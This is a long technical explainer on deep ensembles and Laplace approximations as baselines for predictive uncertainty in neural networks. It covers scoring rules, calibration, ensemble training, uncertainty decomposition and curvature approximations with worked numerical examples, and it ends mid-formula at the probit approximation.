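# Deep ensembles and Laplace approximations as baselines for uncertainty in deep learning

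## What is predictive uncertainty, and how is it scored?

Deep ensembles and Laplace approximations both estimate how much to trust a neural network's prediction. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set during training so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. A deep ensemble trains several copies of the same network from different random starting weights and averages their predictions. A Laplace approximation takes a single trained network and places a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around its weights, which gives the output a margin of error. Researchers usually compare new methods for estimating uncertainty with one or both of these.

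All such methods produce a predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities a model assigns to the possible outputs for a given input. For a photograph of an animal, these might be 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. Predictive uncertainty is the spread of that distribution, and an estimate is useful if the spread is wide on the inputs where the model tends to be wrong. A hospital could then send scans with a wide spread to a doctor and let the model handle the rest.

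### Why one network's confidence is not enough

An ordinary classifier already outputs probabilities. Its last layer computes a raw score z_k, called a logit, for each class k, and the softmax function turns the logits into numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The largest of these is the network's confidence, which can be too high or too low. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and found that its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 16.5 percentage points on average. Newer architectures often do better without any correction, according to a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. In any case, a simple rescaling, described below, removes most of the mismatch.

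Rescaling the logits does not help with inputs unlike anything in the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of a ReLU network, a very common type, approaches 100% as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. The units in a ReLU network output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, which makes the whole network piecewise linear. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it eventually reaches a region where each logit changes linearly with the factor, at its own rate. The gap between the top logit and the others then grows without limit, so the softmax confidence approaches 100%. Dividing all the logits by a constant only delays this. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not cover images directly, but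 it does show that high softmax confidence is no evidence that the training data contained anything similar to the input.

### Noise and ignorance

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses an unfamiliar coin to separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right. The next flip is uncertain both because flips are random and because the coin's bias is unknown. A thousand flips would settle the bias, but the next flip would still be random. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to a system that must always answer. The source does matter a good deal when the system can decline to answer or collect more data.

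The coin also shows how to handle ignorance with probability. Write w for the chance of heads and D for the flips so far. A prior, p(w), spreads belief over the possible values of w before any data arrive. Bayes' rule converts it into the posterior:

p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / Z

Here p(D|w) is the probability of the data if w is correct, and Z is the constant that makes the posterior integrate to one. Suppose the prior is flat and the first two flips both land heads. The posterior is then 3w², which peaks at w = 1. Using only the peak predicts a third head with certainty, while averaging over all values of w, weighted by the posterior, gives a probability of ∫₀¹ w · 3w² dw = 3/4, which is much more sensible after two flips.

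For a neural network, w stands for all the weights together, and the same averaging gives the predictive integral:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

The Bayesian prediction for an input x averages the predictions from all settings of the weights, counting each in proportion to how plausible the training data make it. Ordinary training instead finds a single setting by minimising the sum of minus the log probabilities of the training outputs, usually with weight decay, a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Laplace Redux* that, up to a constant, this penalty is minus the log of a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ, and the whole loss is minus the log of the posterior. The trained network is therefore at a peak of the posterior, though perhaps only a local one. It is called the MAP (maximum a posteriori) network, and λ is called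 the prior precision.

Using only the MAP network amounts to replacing the posterior with a single spike, as the person who predicted a third head with certainty did. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that this is the fundamental cause of overconfidence. Many different weight settings of a large network can fit the same data, and picking one discards the information that the others disagree about a test point.

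The averaging also gives the standard way to measure the two kinds of uncertainty. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how spread out a distribution is, and the entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions leaves the mutual information between the output and the weights. This is large when plausible models disagree, and researchers treat it as the epistemic part. After two heads in two flips, the total is 0.56 (in natural-log units), of which 0.10 is epistemic. After 600 heads in 1,000 flips, the total is higher, 0.67, but less than 0.001 of it is epistemic.

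*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that with finite data this quantity is only an estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove, and sometimes a poor one. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that it can remain unchanged however much data of the same kind is added, if those data never include the inputs on which the candidate models differ.

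### Two ways around an impossible integral

The integral takes one line for the coin, but nobody can compute it for a deep network, which has millions or billions of weights and an output that depends on them in a way no formula can integrate. Summing over a grid fails too, because ten values for each of a million weights gives 10^1,000,000 points. The constant Z is an integral over the same weights, so we can't compute the posterior density even at a single point. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that draw samples from the posterior step by step, would converge to the right answer given unlimited time, but it takes too much computation for most networks that people use.

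A deep ensemble puts a short sum where the integral was:

p(y|x,D) ≈ (1/M) Σ_m p(y|x,w_m)

The w_m are the weights of M separately trained networks, and M is commonly five. A Laplace approximation instead keeps the integral and replaces the posterior with something manageable:

p(w|D) ≈ N(w; w_MAP, Σ)

The Laplace approximation is a Gaussian centred on the MAP network, with a covariance Σ that is wide in the directions where the loss is flat. Averaging over it usually takes random samples or a further simplifying formula. An ensemble averages a few networks that may lie far apart, while the Gaussian covers the neighbourhood of one. Only the Laplace approximation was originally an estimate of the Bayesian average over networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed ensembles as an alternative to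 Bayesian neural networks, and Wilson and Izmailov argued for reading them as approximate Bayesian averaging.

### Scoring probabilities against outcomes

Test sets record what happened and not how probable it was, so every score has to compare probabilities with outcomes. The most common is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, the average of minus the log probability that the model gave to the true output:

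NLL = −(1/n) Σ_i ln p(y_i|x_i)

The Brier score is a squared error on the probabilities. With t_ik equal to 1 if k is the true class of example i and 0 otherwise,

Brier = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k (p_ik − t_ik)²

Some papers, including that of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, also divide by the number of classes, so Brier scores from different papers may be on different scales. Lower is better for both scores, and both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, forecasting heads with probability q gives an expected NLL of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7.

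Four invented predictions for animal photographs show how the scores behave:

| Probabilities for cat, dog, fox | True class | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | cat | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | cat | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | cat | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | dog | 4.61 | 1.94 |
| Average | | 1.47 | 0.66 |

The first row's NLL is −ln 0.70 = 0.36, and its Brier score is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. The first three predictions are all correct, so they count the same for accuracy, but the hesitant one scores much worse than the confident one on both measures. The confident mistake in the fourth row accounts for about three quarters of the total on either score. If that mistake were even more confident, with 0.998 on cat and 0.001 on dog, the NLL would rise from 4.61 to 6.91, but the Brier score would rise only from 1.94 to 1.99 because it can never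 exceed 2. A few very confident errors can therefore decide an NLL comparison.

### Calibration and temperature

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Expected calibration error, ECE, sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |acc(b) − conf(b)|

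n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, acc(b) is the fraction of them that are correct, and conf(b) is their average confidence. In the table, with ten equal bins, the two predictions at 0.98 share a bin in which half are right, a gap of 0.48. The other two are each alone in their bins, with gaps of 0.30 and 0.60, so the ECE is 0.465. Four predictions are too few for a real estimate, and the result also depends on the choice of bins. ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A model that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies is useless but has an ECE near zero, so papers tend to report ECE alongside NLL or accuracy.

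The usual fix is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed. It divides every logit by a single number T before the softmax, choosing T to minimise NLL on held-out data. A T above 1 spreads the probabilities more evenly across the classes. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. On the CIFAR-100 network above, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It is a post hoc method, meaning it works on a trained network without retraining.

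Temperature scaling cannot distinguish between inputs with identical logits, which partly explains why people use ensembles or Laplace approximations. Applying T = 2 to the last two predictions in the table changes both to 0.83, 0.08, 0.08. The NLL of the mistake falls from 4.61 to 2.48 and the NLL of the correct prediction rises from 0.02 to 0.18, so their total falls. But the cat and dog photographs still have identical probabilities, as they would at any T. A second network that gave different probabilities for the dog could tell them apart.

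### Unfamiliar inputs

The discussion so far assumes that test inputs resemble the training data. Under distribution shift they do not, for example because the images come from a different camera or hospital, or because researchers have blurred them. A widely used benchmark applies 16 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images, each at five levels of severity. The labels remain valid, so NLL, Brier score and ECE still apply. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) reports that earlier studies found both accuracy and calibration get worse under shift. A temperature chosen on ordinary data is not guaranteed to calibrate the model on shifted data.

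More extreme is out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different source altogether, such as photographs of house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Often no available answer is correct, so scores based on the true class have nothing to work with. What evaluators test instead is whether an uncertainty score u, for instance one minus the confidence or the entropy of the prediction, is higher on the strange inputs than on the ordinary ones. The AUROC is the probability that it is, for one input picked at random from each group:

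AUROC = P(u(x_OOD) > u(x_ordinary)) + ½ P(u(x_OOD) = u(x_ordinary))

If three ordinary images score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and two OOD images score 0.5 and 0.9, the OOD image scores higher in five of the six ordinary-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can be badly calibrated and have an excellent AUROC, or the reverse.

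### Baselines, and where these two came from

A baseline is a known method tested on the same data as a new one, so that readers can judge whether the new method adds anything. In this literature, a plain network's softmax confidence is the low baseline and a deep ensemble is the high one. Gillis and Trappenberg grade every method they review on this scale, where "high" means comparable to a deep ensemble and "low" means near or below softmax confidence. A Laplace approximation is a different sort of baseline because it tests what one can get from a single network after training. A new method that needs special training is hard to justify if it does no better than a Laplace approximation.

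Ensembles and Laplace approximations are both older than deep learning. In *Neural Network Ensembles*, Hansen and Salamon (1990) showed that combining several similar networks reduces the error that remains after tuning a single one. They focused on classification performance and paid little attention to uncertainty. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) gave networks error bars on their weights and outputs. Daxberger and colleagues credit MacKay with bringing the Laplace approximation, an eighteenth-century technique, to neural networks. In a companion paper, *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (1992), MacKay argued that a classifier should average over the posterior, and found that the resulting "moderation" of the most probable network's outputs improved performance.

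The modern form of the ensemble dates from a December 2016 preprint, published in 2017, in which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested independently trained networks specifically on the quality of their uncertainty. They called the method a "simple yet strong baseline", a description that others adopted. The Laplace approximation was adopted more slowly for large networks, largely because the curvature matrix it needs grows with the square of the number of weights. By 2021 less computationally demanding approximations to that matrix were available, and Daxberger and colleagues released a software library that applies them to an existing network in a few lines of code.

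## How does a deep ensemble produce an uncertainty estimate?

The uncertainty of a deep ensemble has two sources. Each member outputs a whole predictive distribution, which may be wide, and the members' distributions may differ from one another. The recipe that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues published covers both:

1. Choose a proper scoring rule, such as NLL, as the training loss.
2. Start M networks of the same design from different random weights (M = 5 by default).
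3. Train each network separately on all the training data, in its own random order, with adversarial examples as an optional extra.
4. Average the M predictive distributions with equal weight.

Most of this is what people do anyway when they train a network, which accounts for much of the method's appeal.

### Training one member

For classification, step 1 changes nothing, because the usual loss (softmax cross-entropy) is already the NLL. Regression, where the output is a number such as a house price, takes more work. A regression network usually outputs one number and minimises the squared error, so its output gives no indication of how far off it might be. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead used a network with two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and treated the true value y as a draw from a Gaussian with that mean and variance. The loss for one example is then

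−ln p(y|x) = ½ ln σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + constant

The fraction penalises errors that are large compared with the predicted variance, and the logarithm penalises a large variance. If the predicted mean is off by 1, the loss (without the constant) is 0.50 for a predicted variance of 1, 1.31 for a variance of 0.25 and 0.82 for a variance of 4. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so over many similar inputs the network minimises the loss by predicting their average squared error. In this way it learns the level of noise, which can vary from input to input.

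Training with this loss often gets stuck in a poor fit, according to *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022). The gradient for the mean is (μ − y)/σ², so an example with a large predicted variance has little influence on the mean. Where the fit starts out bad, the predicted variance rises, which reduces the influence of those examples and keeps the fit bad. The predicted variance then includes the misfit as if it were noise. Averaging several members does not fix this if they all get stuck in the same region. The paper's remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's gradient by σ^(2β). Setting β = 0 gives the original loss, β = 1 gives the squared-error gradient for the mean, and the paper recommends 0.5 as a starting point. *DeepUQ* (2024), a study of aleatoric uncertainty, trained its deep ensemble with this modified loss.

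Adversarial training is the optional part of step 3. An adversarial example is a training input that someone has altered very slightly in order to increase the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ)

Here ∇ₓ ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and ε is a small constant, by default 1% of the input's range. For pixel values from 0 to 255, each pixel moves up or down by 2.55. The network then trains on both x and x′ with the same target, which pushes it to give similar predictions for nearly identical inputs.

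### Why every member sees all the data

The members share an architecture and a dataset, and differ only in their starting weights and the order in which they see the examples. Older ensemble methods often used bagging, in which each member trains on a bootstrap sample, meaning N examples drawn with replacement from the N available. The chance that a given example appears at least once in the sample is

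1 − (1 − 1/N)^N ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632

Bagging trains each member on a bootstrap sample, which holds only about 63% of the distinct training examples. If training always ends at the same solution, as it does for some simpler models, resampling is a good way to make the members differ. Neural networks already reach different solutions from different random starts, so bagging leaves out over a third of each member's data to add variety that the ensemble mostly has already. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse.

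*Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) had already reported the same for accuracy. To find the cause, that study also trained on 31,500 distinct CIFAR-10 images, about 63% of the full set. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, which suggests that the missing examples caused the drop, not the repeated ones. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the share of distinct examples and still found no benefit from bagging over simpler baselines. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) also found no improvement from bagging, and in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) the bagged ensembles did worse in every experiment.

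Because the members all train on the full dataset, differences between them don't reflect how the predictions would have changed with a different training sample from the same source. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, estimated how much uncertainty this leaves out. They gave the training examples random weights, which mimics drawing a new sample without dropping any example, and trained an ensemble on each reweighted dataset. This let them divide the epistemic uncertainty into a part due to the random seed and a part due to the data. On average, the data part was 11% of the size of the seed part on CIFAR-10, 30% on ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes), 37% on news articles, and 66% on skin-lesion images, which had only 900 training examples. An ordinary ensemble captures most of the seed part and none of the data part, so it probably understates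 epistemic uncertainty more when data are scarce. The percentages are rough, since the theory behind the estimator assumes that one setting of the network's weights is exactly right, which is doubtful for deep networks.

### Combining the members in regression

Each regression member outputs a Gaussian, so the equal-weight average is a mixture of M Gaussians. Its mean and variance are

μ\* = (1/M) Σ_m μ_m

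σ\*² = (1/M) Σ_m σ_m² + (1/M) Σ_m (μ_m − μ\*)²

The total variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. The average variance is the aleatoric part, because it is the noise that the members predict. The variance of the means is the epistemic part, and it would be zero if all the members predicted the same mean.

Suppose five members predict means of 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.4 and 2.0 for some input, each with a noise variance of 0.25. The ensemble mean is 10.5/5 = 2.1. The squared distances from this mean are 0.01, 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.032. The total variance is 0.25 + 0.032 = 0.282, of which about 11% is epistemic. A 95% interval runs from about 1.06 to 3.14.

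If the same members had been trained on squared error alone, they would not have predicted noise variances, and the spread of their means would be the only measure of uncertainty. The interval would run from 1.75 to 2.45, which is far too narrow for the observations.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance, which makes intervals easy to compute but discards the mixture's shape. If half the members predicted values near 0 and half near 10, the single Gaussian would peak at 5, a value that has low probability under every member. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that the variance split also misses some disagreement because it uses only means and variances. For example, two members with the same mean but noise variances of 0.1 and 0.4 disagree, yet the epistemic term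 is zero.

### Combining the members in classification

In classification, the ensemble averages the members' probabilities for each class. Entropy then takes the place of variance. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out both the variance split and the entropy split for Bayesian networks. Applied to an ensemble, the entropy split is

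H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I

where p_m is the prediction of member m, p̄ is the average prediction and H is entropy. This is the split used for the coin, with members in place of possible biases: I is the mutual information, or epistemic part, and the average of the members' entropies is the aleatoric part.

Take five members that give a scan the following probabilities of showing a tumour:

| Member | Probability of tumour | Entropy (nats) |
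|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.673 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.611 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.487 |

The entropy of the averaged prediction is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.611. Subtracting the mean entropy of 0.487 leaves a mutual information of 0.124, so about a fifth of the uncertainty is epistemic. If all five members gave 0.7, the averaged prediction and total entropy would be the same, but the mutual information would be zero. The two cases are therefore indistinguishable from the averaged prediction alone, although a second opinion or more training data would be more likely to help when the members disagree.

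The ensemble averages its members' probabilities. Gillis and Trappenberg note that averaging the logits instead changes the ensemble's confidence and calibration. In this example, averaging the logits would give a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.70, because the logit scale gives more weight to the confident members.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement by adding up the Kullback–Leibler divergences (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between each member's prediction and the average, instead of using the entropy split. The sum is exactly M times the mutual information, or 0.62 for the scan.

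### What the original experiments found

The 2016 paper compared ensembles mainly with two approximations to Bayesian averaging, MC dropout and probabilistic backpropagation. MC dropout switches off random units at test time and averages the results of several passes. Probabilistic backpropagation keeps a distribution for every weight during training. The paper did not compare ensembles with a Laplace approximation.

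"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" first tests the method on a toy problem of 20 noisy points on the curve y = x³. Five networks trained on squared error estimated the uncertainty less well than networks that learned the variance, and adding an ensemble helped most at inputs far from the data. The next test used small networks with one hidden layer on ten standard regression datasets. With five members, the ensemble had a lower NLL than MC dropout on eight of the ten. Some of these gains were clear (1.38 against 1.99 on a dataset about the energy use of buildings), while others were well within the error bars (2.79 against 2.80 on power-plant output). The ensemble's root-mean-square error was higher than that of MC dropout on eight of the ten datasets, though often by little, and the paper attributes this to training on NLL instead of squared error.

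An appendix separates the effect of learning the variance from the effect of ensembling. These are some of its NLL results:

| Dataset | Five networks, squared error | One network, mean and variance | Five networks, mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 17.28 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Energy | 9.54 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Power plant | 35.78 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
| Protein | 40.98 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

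Most of the improvement comes from the variance output, and going from one network to five adds comparatively little. The scores in the squared-error column are so bad because the spread of five squared-error networks gives intervals that are too narrow. In a calibration test on a dataset of song release years, intervals based on that spread held only 20% of the true values when they should have held 80%. These datasets are small and the test inputs resemble the training inputs, so the members' predictions have few chances to differ, and the results are weak evidence of how ensembles behave on unfamiliar inputs.

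Ensembling has a larger effect in the image experiments. On handwritten digits (MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN), ensembles beat MC dropout on accuracy, NLL and Brier score at equal numbers of members and dropout passes. The ImageNet experiments varied only the ensemble size, because of the computation required. Going from one network to five cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1% and the NLL from 0.959 to 0.809. Ten networks reduced them further, to 18.7% and 0.789.

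One test of unknown classes used networks trained on digits and tested on images of letters, for which predictions should ideally have high entropy. The ensemble's entropy on letters rose with the number of members, much faster than with MC dropout, which still gave some letters near-certain labels. Results were similar for a network trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects. Among ensembles trained only on ImageNet's dogs, larger ones were also more uncertain about non-dog images. The evidence consists of histograms, without an AUROC or similar score, so it shows a tendency but not how many unfamiliar inputs a user would catch. An ensemble also does not flag an unfamiliar input if every member mistakes it for the same familiar class, and the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1.

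### What later practice kept

The basic procedure has hardly changed. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a large benchmark of uncertainty methods under distribution shift, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained ten networks independently on the whole dataset from random initialisations. In *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Thuy and Benoit (2024) describe the same procedure for classifying industrial parts, averaging the probabilities with equal weights and then applying the entropy split.

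Later work mostly dropped adversarial training, so "deep ensemble" in later comparisons nearly always means the version without it. In the original experiments, adversarial training helped on MNIST at every ensemble size, but on SVHN the benefit shrank as members were added, and on the regression datasets it made no significant difference. It also adds computation to every training step. The original paper called it "not strictly necessary in all cases". Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) explicitly left it out in *Deep Ensembles*, although Lakshminarayanan had helped propose it, and *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles* (2019) tested it as a separate variant of the basic method.

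## How does a Laplace approximation add uncertainty to an already trained network?

A deep ensemble needs several training runs, whereas a Laplace approximation needs only one trained network and the shape of the training loss around its weights. If a small change to the weights in some direction raises the loss sharply, the data constrain the weights tightly in that direction. If the loss hardly changes, other weights would fit almost as well, so predictions that depend on that direction are less certain.

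### From the loss to a Gaussian

Write L(w) for the total training loss, including weight decay:

L(w) = −Σ_n ln p(y_n|x_n,w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The posterior is exp(−L(w)) divided by a constant, so any approximation to L gives an approximation to the posterior. Near the MAP network, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

L(w) ≈ L(w_MAP) + gᵀ(w − w_MAP) + ½ (w − w_MAP)ᵀ H (w − w_MAP)

Here g is the gradient of the loss at w_MAP and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the middle term vanishes. Exponentiating minus the rest leaves

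p(w|D) ≈ constant × exp(−½ (w − w_MAP)ᵀ H (w − w_MAP))

This is a Gaussian with mean w_MAP and covariance Σ = H⁻¹.

The coin from the first section shows how accurate the approximation can be. With a flat prior and six heads in ten flips, L(w) = −6 ln w − 4 ln(1 − w), which is lowest at w = 0.6. The second derivative there is 6/0.6² + 4/0.4² = 41.7, so the Gaussian has a variance of 0.024 and a standard deviation of 0.155. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.137 and is slightly lopsided, which a Gaussian cannot reproduce. After 600 heads in 1,000 flips, both standard deviations are 0.0155. After two heads in two flips, the method fails because the posterior peaks at the edge, w = 1, where the slope of the loss is not zero.

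Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, cites a theorem that, under fairly weak conditions, a posterior approaches a Gaussian as the number of observations grows. A Laplace approximation should therefore improve with more data, but this is less reassuring for deep networks, which often have more weights than training examples.

The Hessian has one part from the prior and one from the data:

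H = λI − Σ_n ∇² ln p(y_n|x_n,w_MAP)

The prior adds λ to the curvature in every direction. *Laplace Redux*, by Daxberger and colleagues, writes λ as 1/γ² and gives this term a minus sign in equation 7 that should be a plus. The weight-decay penalty it starts from, ½γ⁻²‖w‖², has second derivative +γ⁻², and with a minus sign a stronger prior would widen the Gaussian instead of narrowing it.

The formula uses the sum of the losses over the training set, but most training code minimises their average, so λ equals the weight-decay setting times the number of examples. For example, a weight decay of 0.0005 on 50,000 images corresponds to λ = 25.

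H is too big to store for a large network. For a network with 11 million weights, it has about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ entries, which would take up nearly 500 terabytes at four bytes each. The user therefore has to decide which weights to treat as uncertain and how to approximate the curvature. They also have to decide how to turn the Gaussian into predictions and which prior precision to use.

### Which weights, and which curvature

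The option that needs the least computation and memory is to place a Gaussian over only the last layer's weights. The earlier layers then act as a fixed function that turns an input x into features φ(x), and the logits are a linear function of those features. A network with 512 features and ten classes has 5,130 last-layer weights, including biases, and their full covariance takes up about 100 megabytes.

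A subnetwork Laplace approximation is a compromise between a last-layer approximation and one over the whole network. It keeps a full covariance over a small subset of weights from anywhere in the network and fixes the rest at their trained values. The ideal subset is the one whose Gaussian is closest to the Gaussian over all the weights, but finding it is a combinatorial problem. Daxberger and colleagues instead treat the weights as independent when choosing the subset and keep those with the largest variances, using rough estimates of those variances.

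The curvature needs approximating as well. For one training example, the Hessian of the loss is

JᵀΛJ − Σ_c r_c ∇²f_c

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. Λ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs, r_c is the residual for output c (for a softmax classifier, 1 if c is the true class and 0 otherwise, minus the predicted probability of c), and ∇²f_c is the Hessian of that output with respect to the weights. The term containing ∇²f_c takes too much computation and can make the full Hessian indefinite, in which case its inverse is not a valid covariance. The GGN drops that term and keeps JᵀΛJ, which is never negative in any direction. Dropping the term changes nothing if the residuals are zero or the outputs are linear in the weights. The outputs are linear in the last-layer weights, so the GGN is the exact Hessian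 for a last-layer Laplace approximation.

For a binary classifier, Λ is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. An example with p = 0.999 contributes only about 0.001 times JᵀJ. When a network fits its training set almost perfectly, the data therefore add little curvature, and the prior precision mostly determines the Gaussian's width.

The empirical Fisher is an alternative to the GGN. It computes the loss gradient for each training example using the actual label, then sums the outer products of each gradient with itself.

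Either matrix is still too large for a whole network, and often for a last layer too. A layer that turns 2,048 features into 1,000 classes has about two million weights, and a full covariance over them would have 4.2 trillion entries. KFAC approximates the curvature of each layer as A ⊗ G, where A measures how the layer's inputs vary together and G measures the same for the gradients with respect to its outputs. For this layer, A and G together have 5.2 million entries. The inverse of A ⊗ G is A⁻¹ ⊗ G⁻¹, so only the two small matrices have to be inverted. KFAC assumes that the inputs and the gradients are independent, and it ignores all correlation between different layers.

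A diagonal approximation goes further and ignores all correlations between weights. A low-rank approximation keeps the directions with the most curvature and treats the rest as if the data gave no information about them.

### Why sampled weights can ruin the predictions

With a GGN covariance over all the weights, averaging the network's outputs over weights drawn from the Gaussian can give very bad predictions. A toy network with two weights shows this. Its output is w₁w₂x, and its only training example is x = 1, y = 1. The noise variance is 0.01 and the prior precision is 1. Both trained weights are about 0.995, so the network predicts 0.99.

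Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same small amount doesn't change the output to first order, so the GGN has no curvature and the Gaussian keeps the prior's standard deviation of 1 in this direction. But if one weight rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the prediction drops from 0.99 to −0.01. Averaged over the Gaussian, the prediction is 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the network no longer fits its only training example. The exact Hessian would give a narrower Gaussian, but the average prediction would still be only 0.74.

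The remedy is to replace the network with its tangent at the trained weights:

f_lin(x,w) = f(x,w_MAP) + J(x)(w − w_MAP)

This linearised network is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in the input. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is Gaussian, so the outputs are Gaussian with mean f(x,w_MAP) and covariance J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ, which can be computed without sampling weights. For regression, the predictive distribution has the same mean, which is the trained network's prediction, and its covariance is this covariance plus the noise variance. In the toy example, the linearised prediction is 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10.

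MacKay linearised the network in 1992, but later work often skipped this step. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) explained why it matters. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) is the exact Hessian of the linearised network, so a Laplace approximation that uses it gives a posterior for that network, and predictions should use the linearised network too. The paper illustrates the problem with a classifier that has a slope and an offset, for which the true posterior allows only positive slopes. The Gaussian approximation is symmetric and so includes some negative slopes, and sampling those produces classifiers whose predictions are reversed.

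They then tested the same KFAC Gaussian with both kinds of prediction on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD data:

| Prediction | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 80.9% | 0.605 | 6.6% | 0.792 |
| Sampled weights | 21.7% | 2.114 | 9.5% | 0.689 |
| Sampled weights, damped Gaussian | 80.8% | 0.588 | 5.2% | 0.783 |
| Linearised network | 81.4% | 0.601 | 8.4% | 0.843 |

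Sampling brought the classifier's NLL close to 2.30, the value for guessing uniformly among ten classes. Linearisation restored the accuracy and improved OOD detection, but compared with the trained network alone, its NLL was almost the same and its ECE was slightly worse. On eight small tabular datasets, sampling always had a worse NLL than the trained network, while linearisation had a better NLL than the trained network on three. Linearisation reliably undoes the damage from sampling, but it doesn't always improve on the original network.

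The damped Gaussian in the table follows an earlier method by Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), which adds the prior to each KFAC factor separately, giving (A + √λI) ⊗ (G + √λI). Expanding this product gives the intended A ⊗ G + λI plus two further terms, which make the Gaussian narrower. Samples then stay closer to the trained weights, where the network still works well. Immer and colleagues regard this as an ad hoc distortion of the posterior and add the prior exactly, using the eigenvalues of the two factors.

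Linearisation also requires computing J(x), which takes one backward pass for each output. For a network with 25 million weights and 1,000 classes, J(x) contains 25 billion numbers per input. A last-layer Laplace approximation avoids this because the derivatives are just the features φ(x), which the network has already computed.

### From an uncertain logit to a probability

A classifier needs one more step, because there is no formula for the average of a softmax over Gaussian logits. It is cheap to sample logits, but for two classes the probit formula avoids sampling altogether. If the logit has mean μ and variance v, then

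p ≈ σ(μ / √(1 + πv/8))

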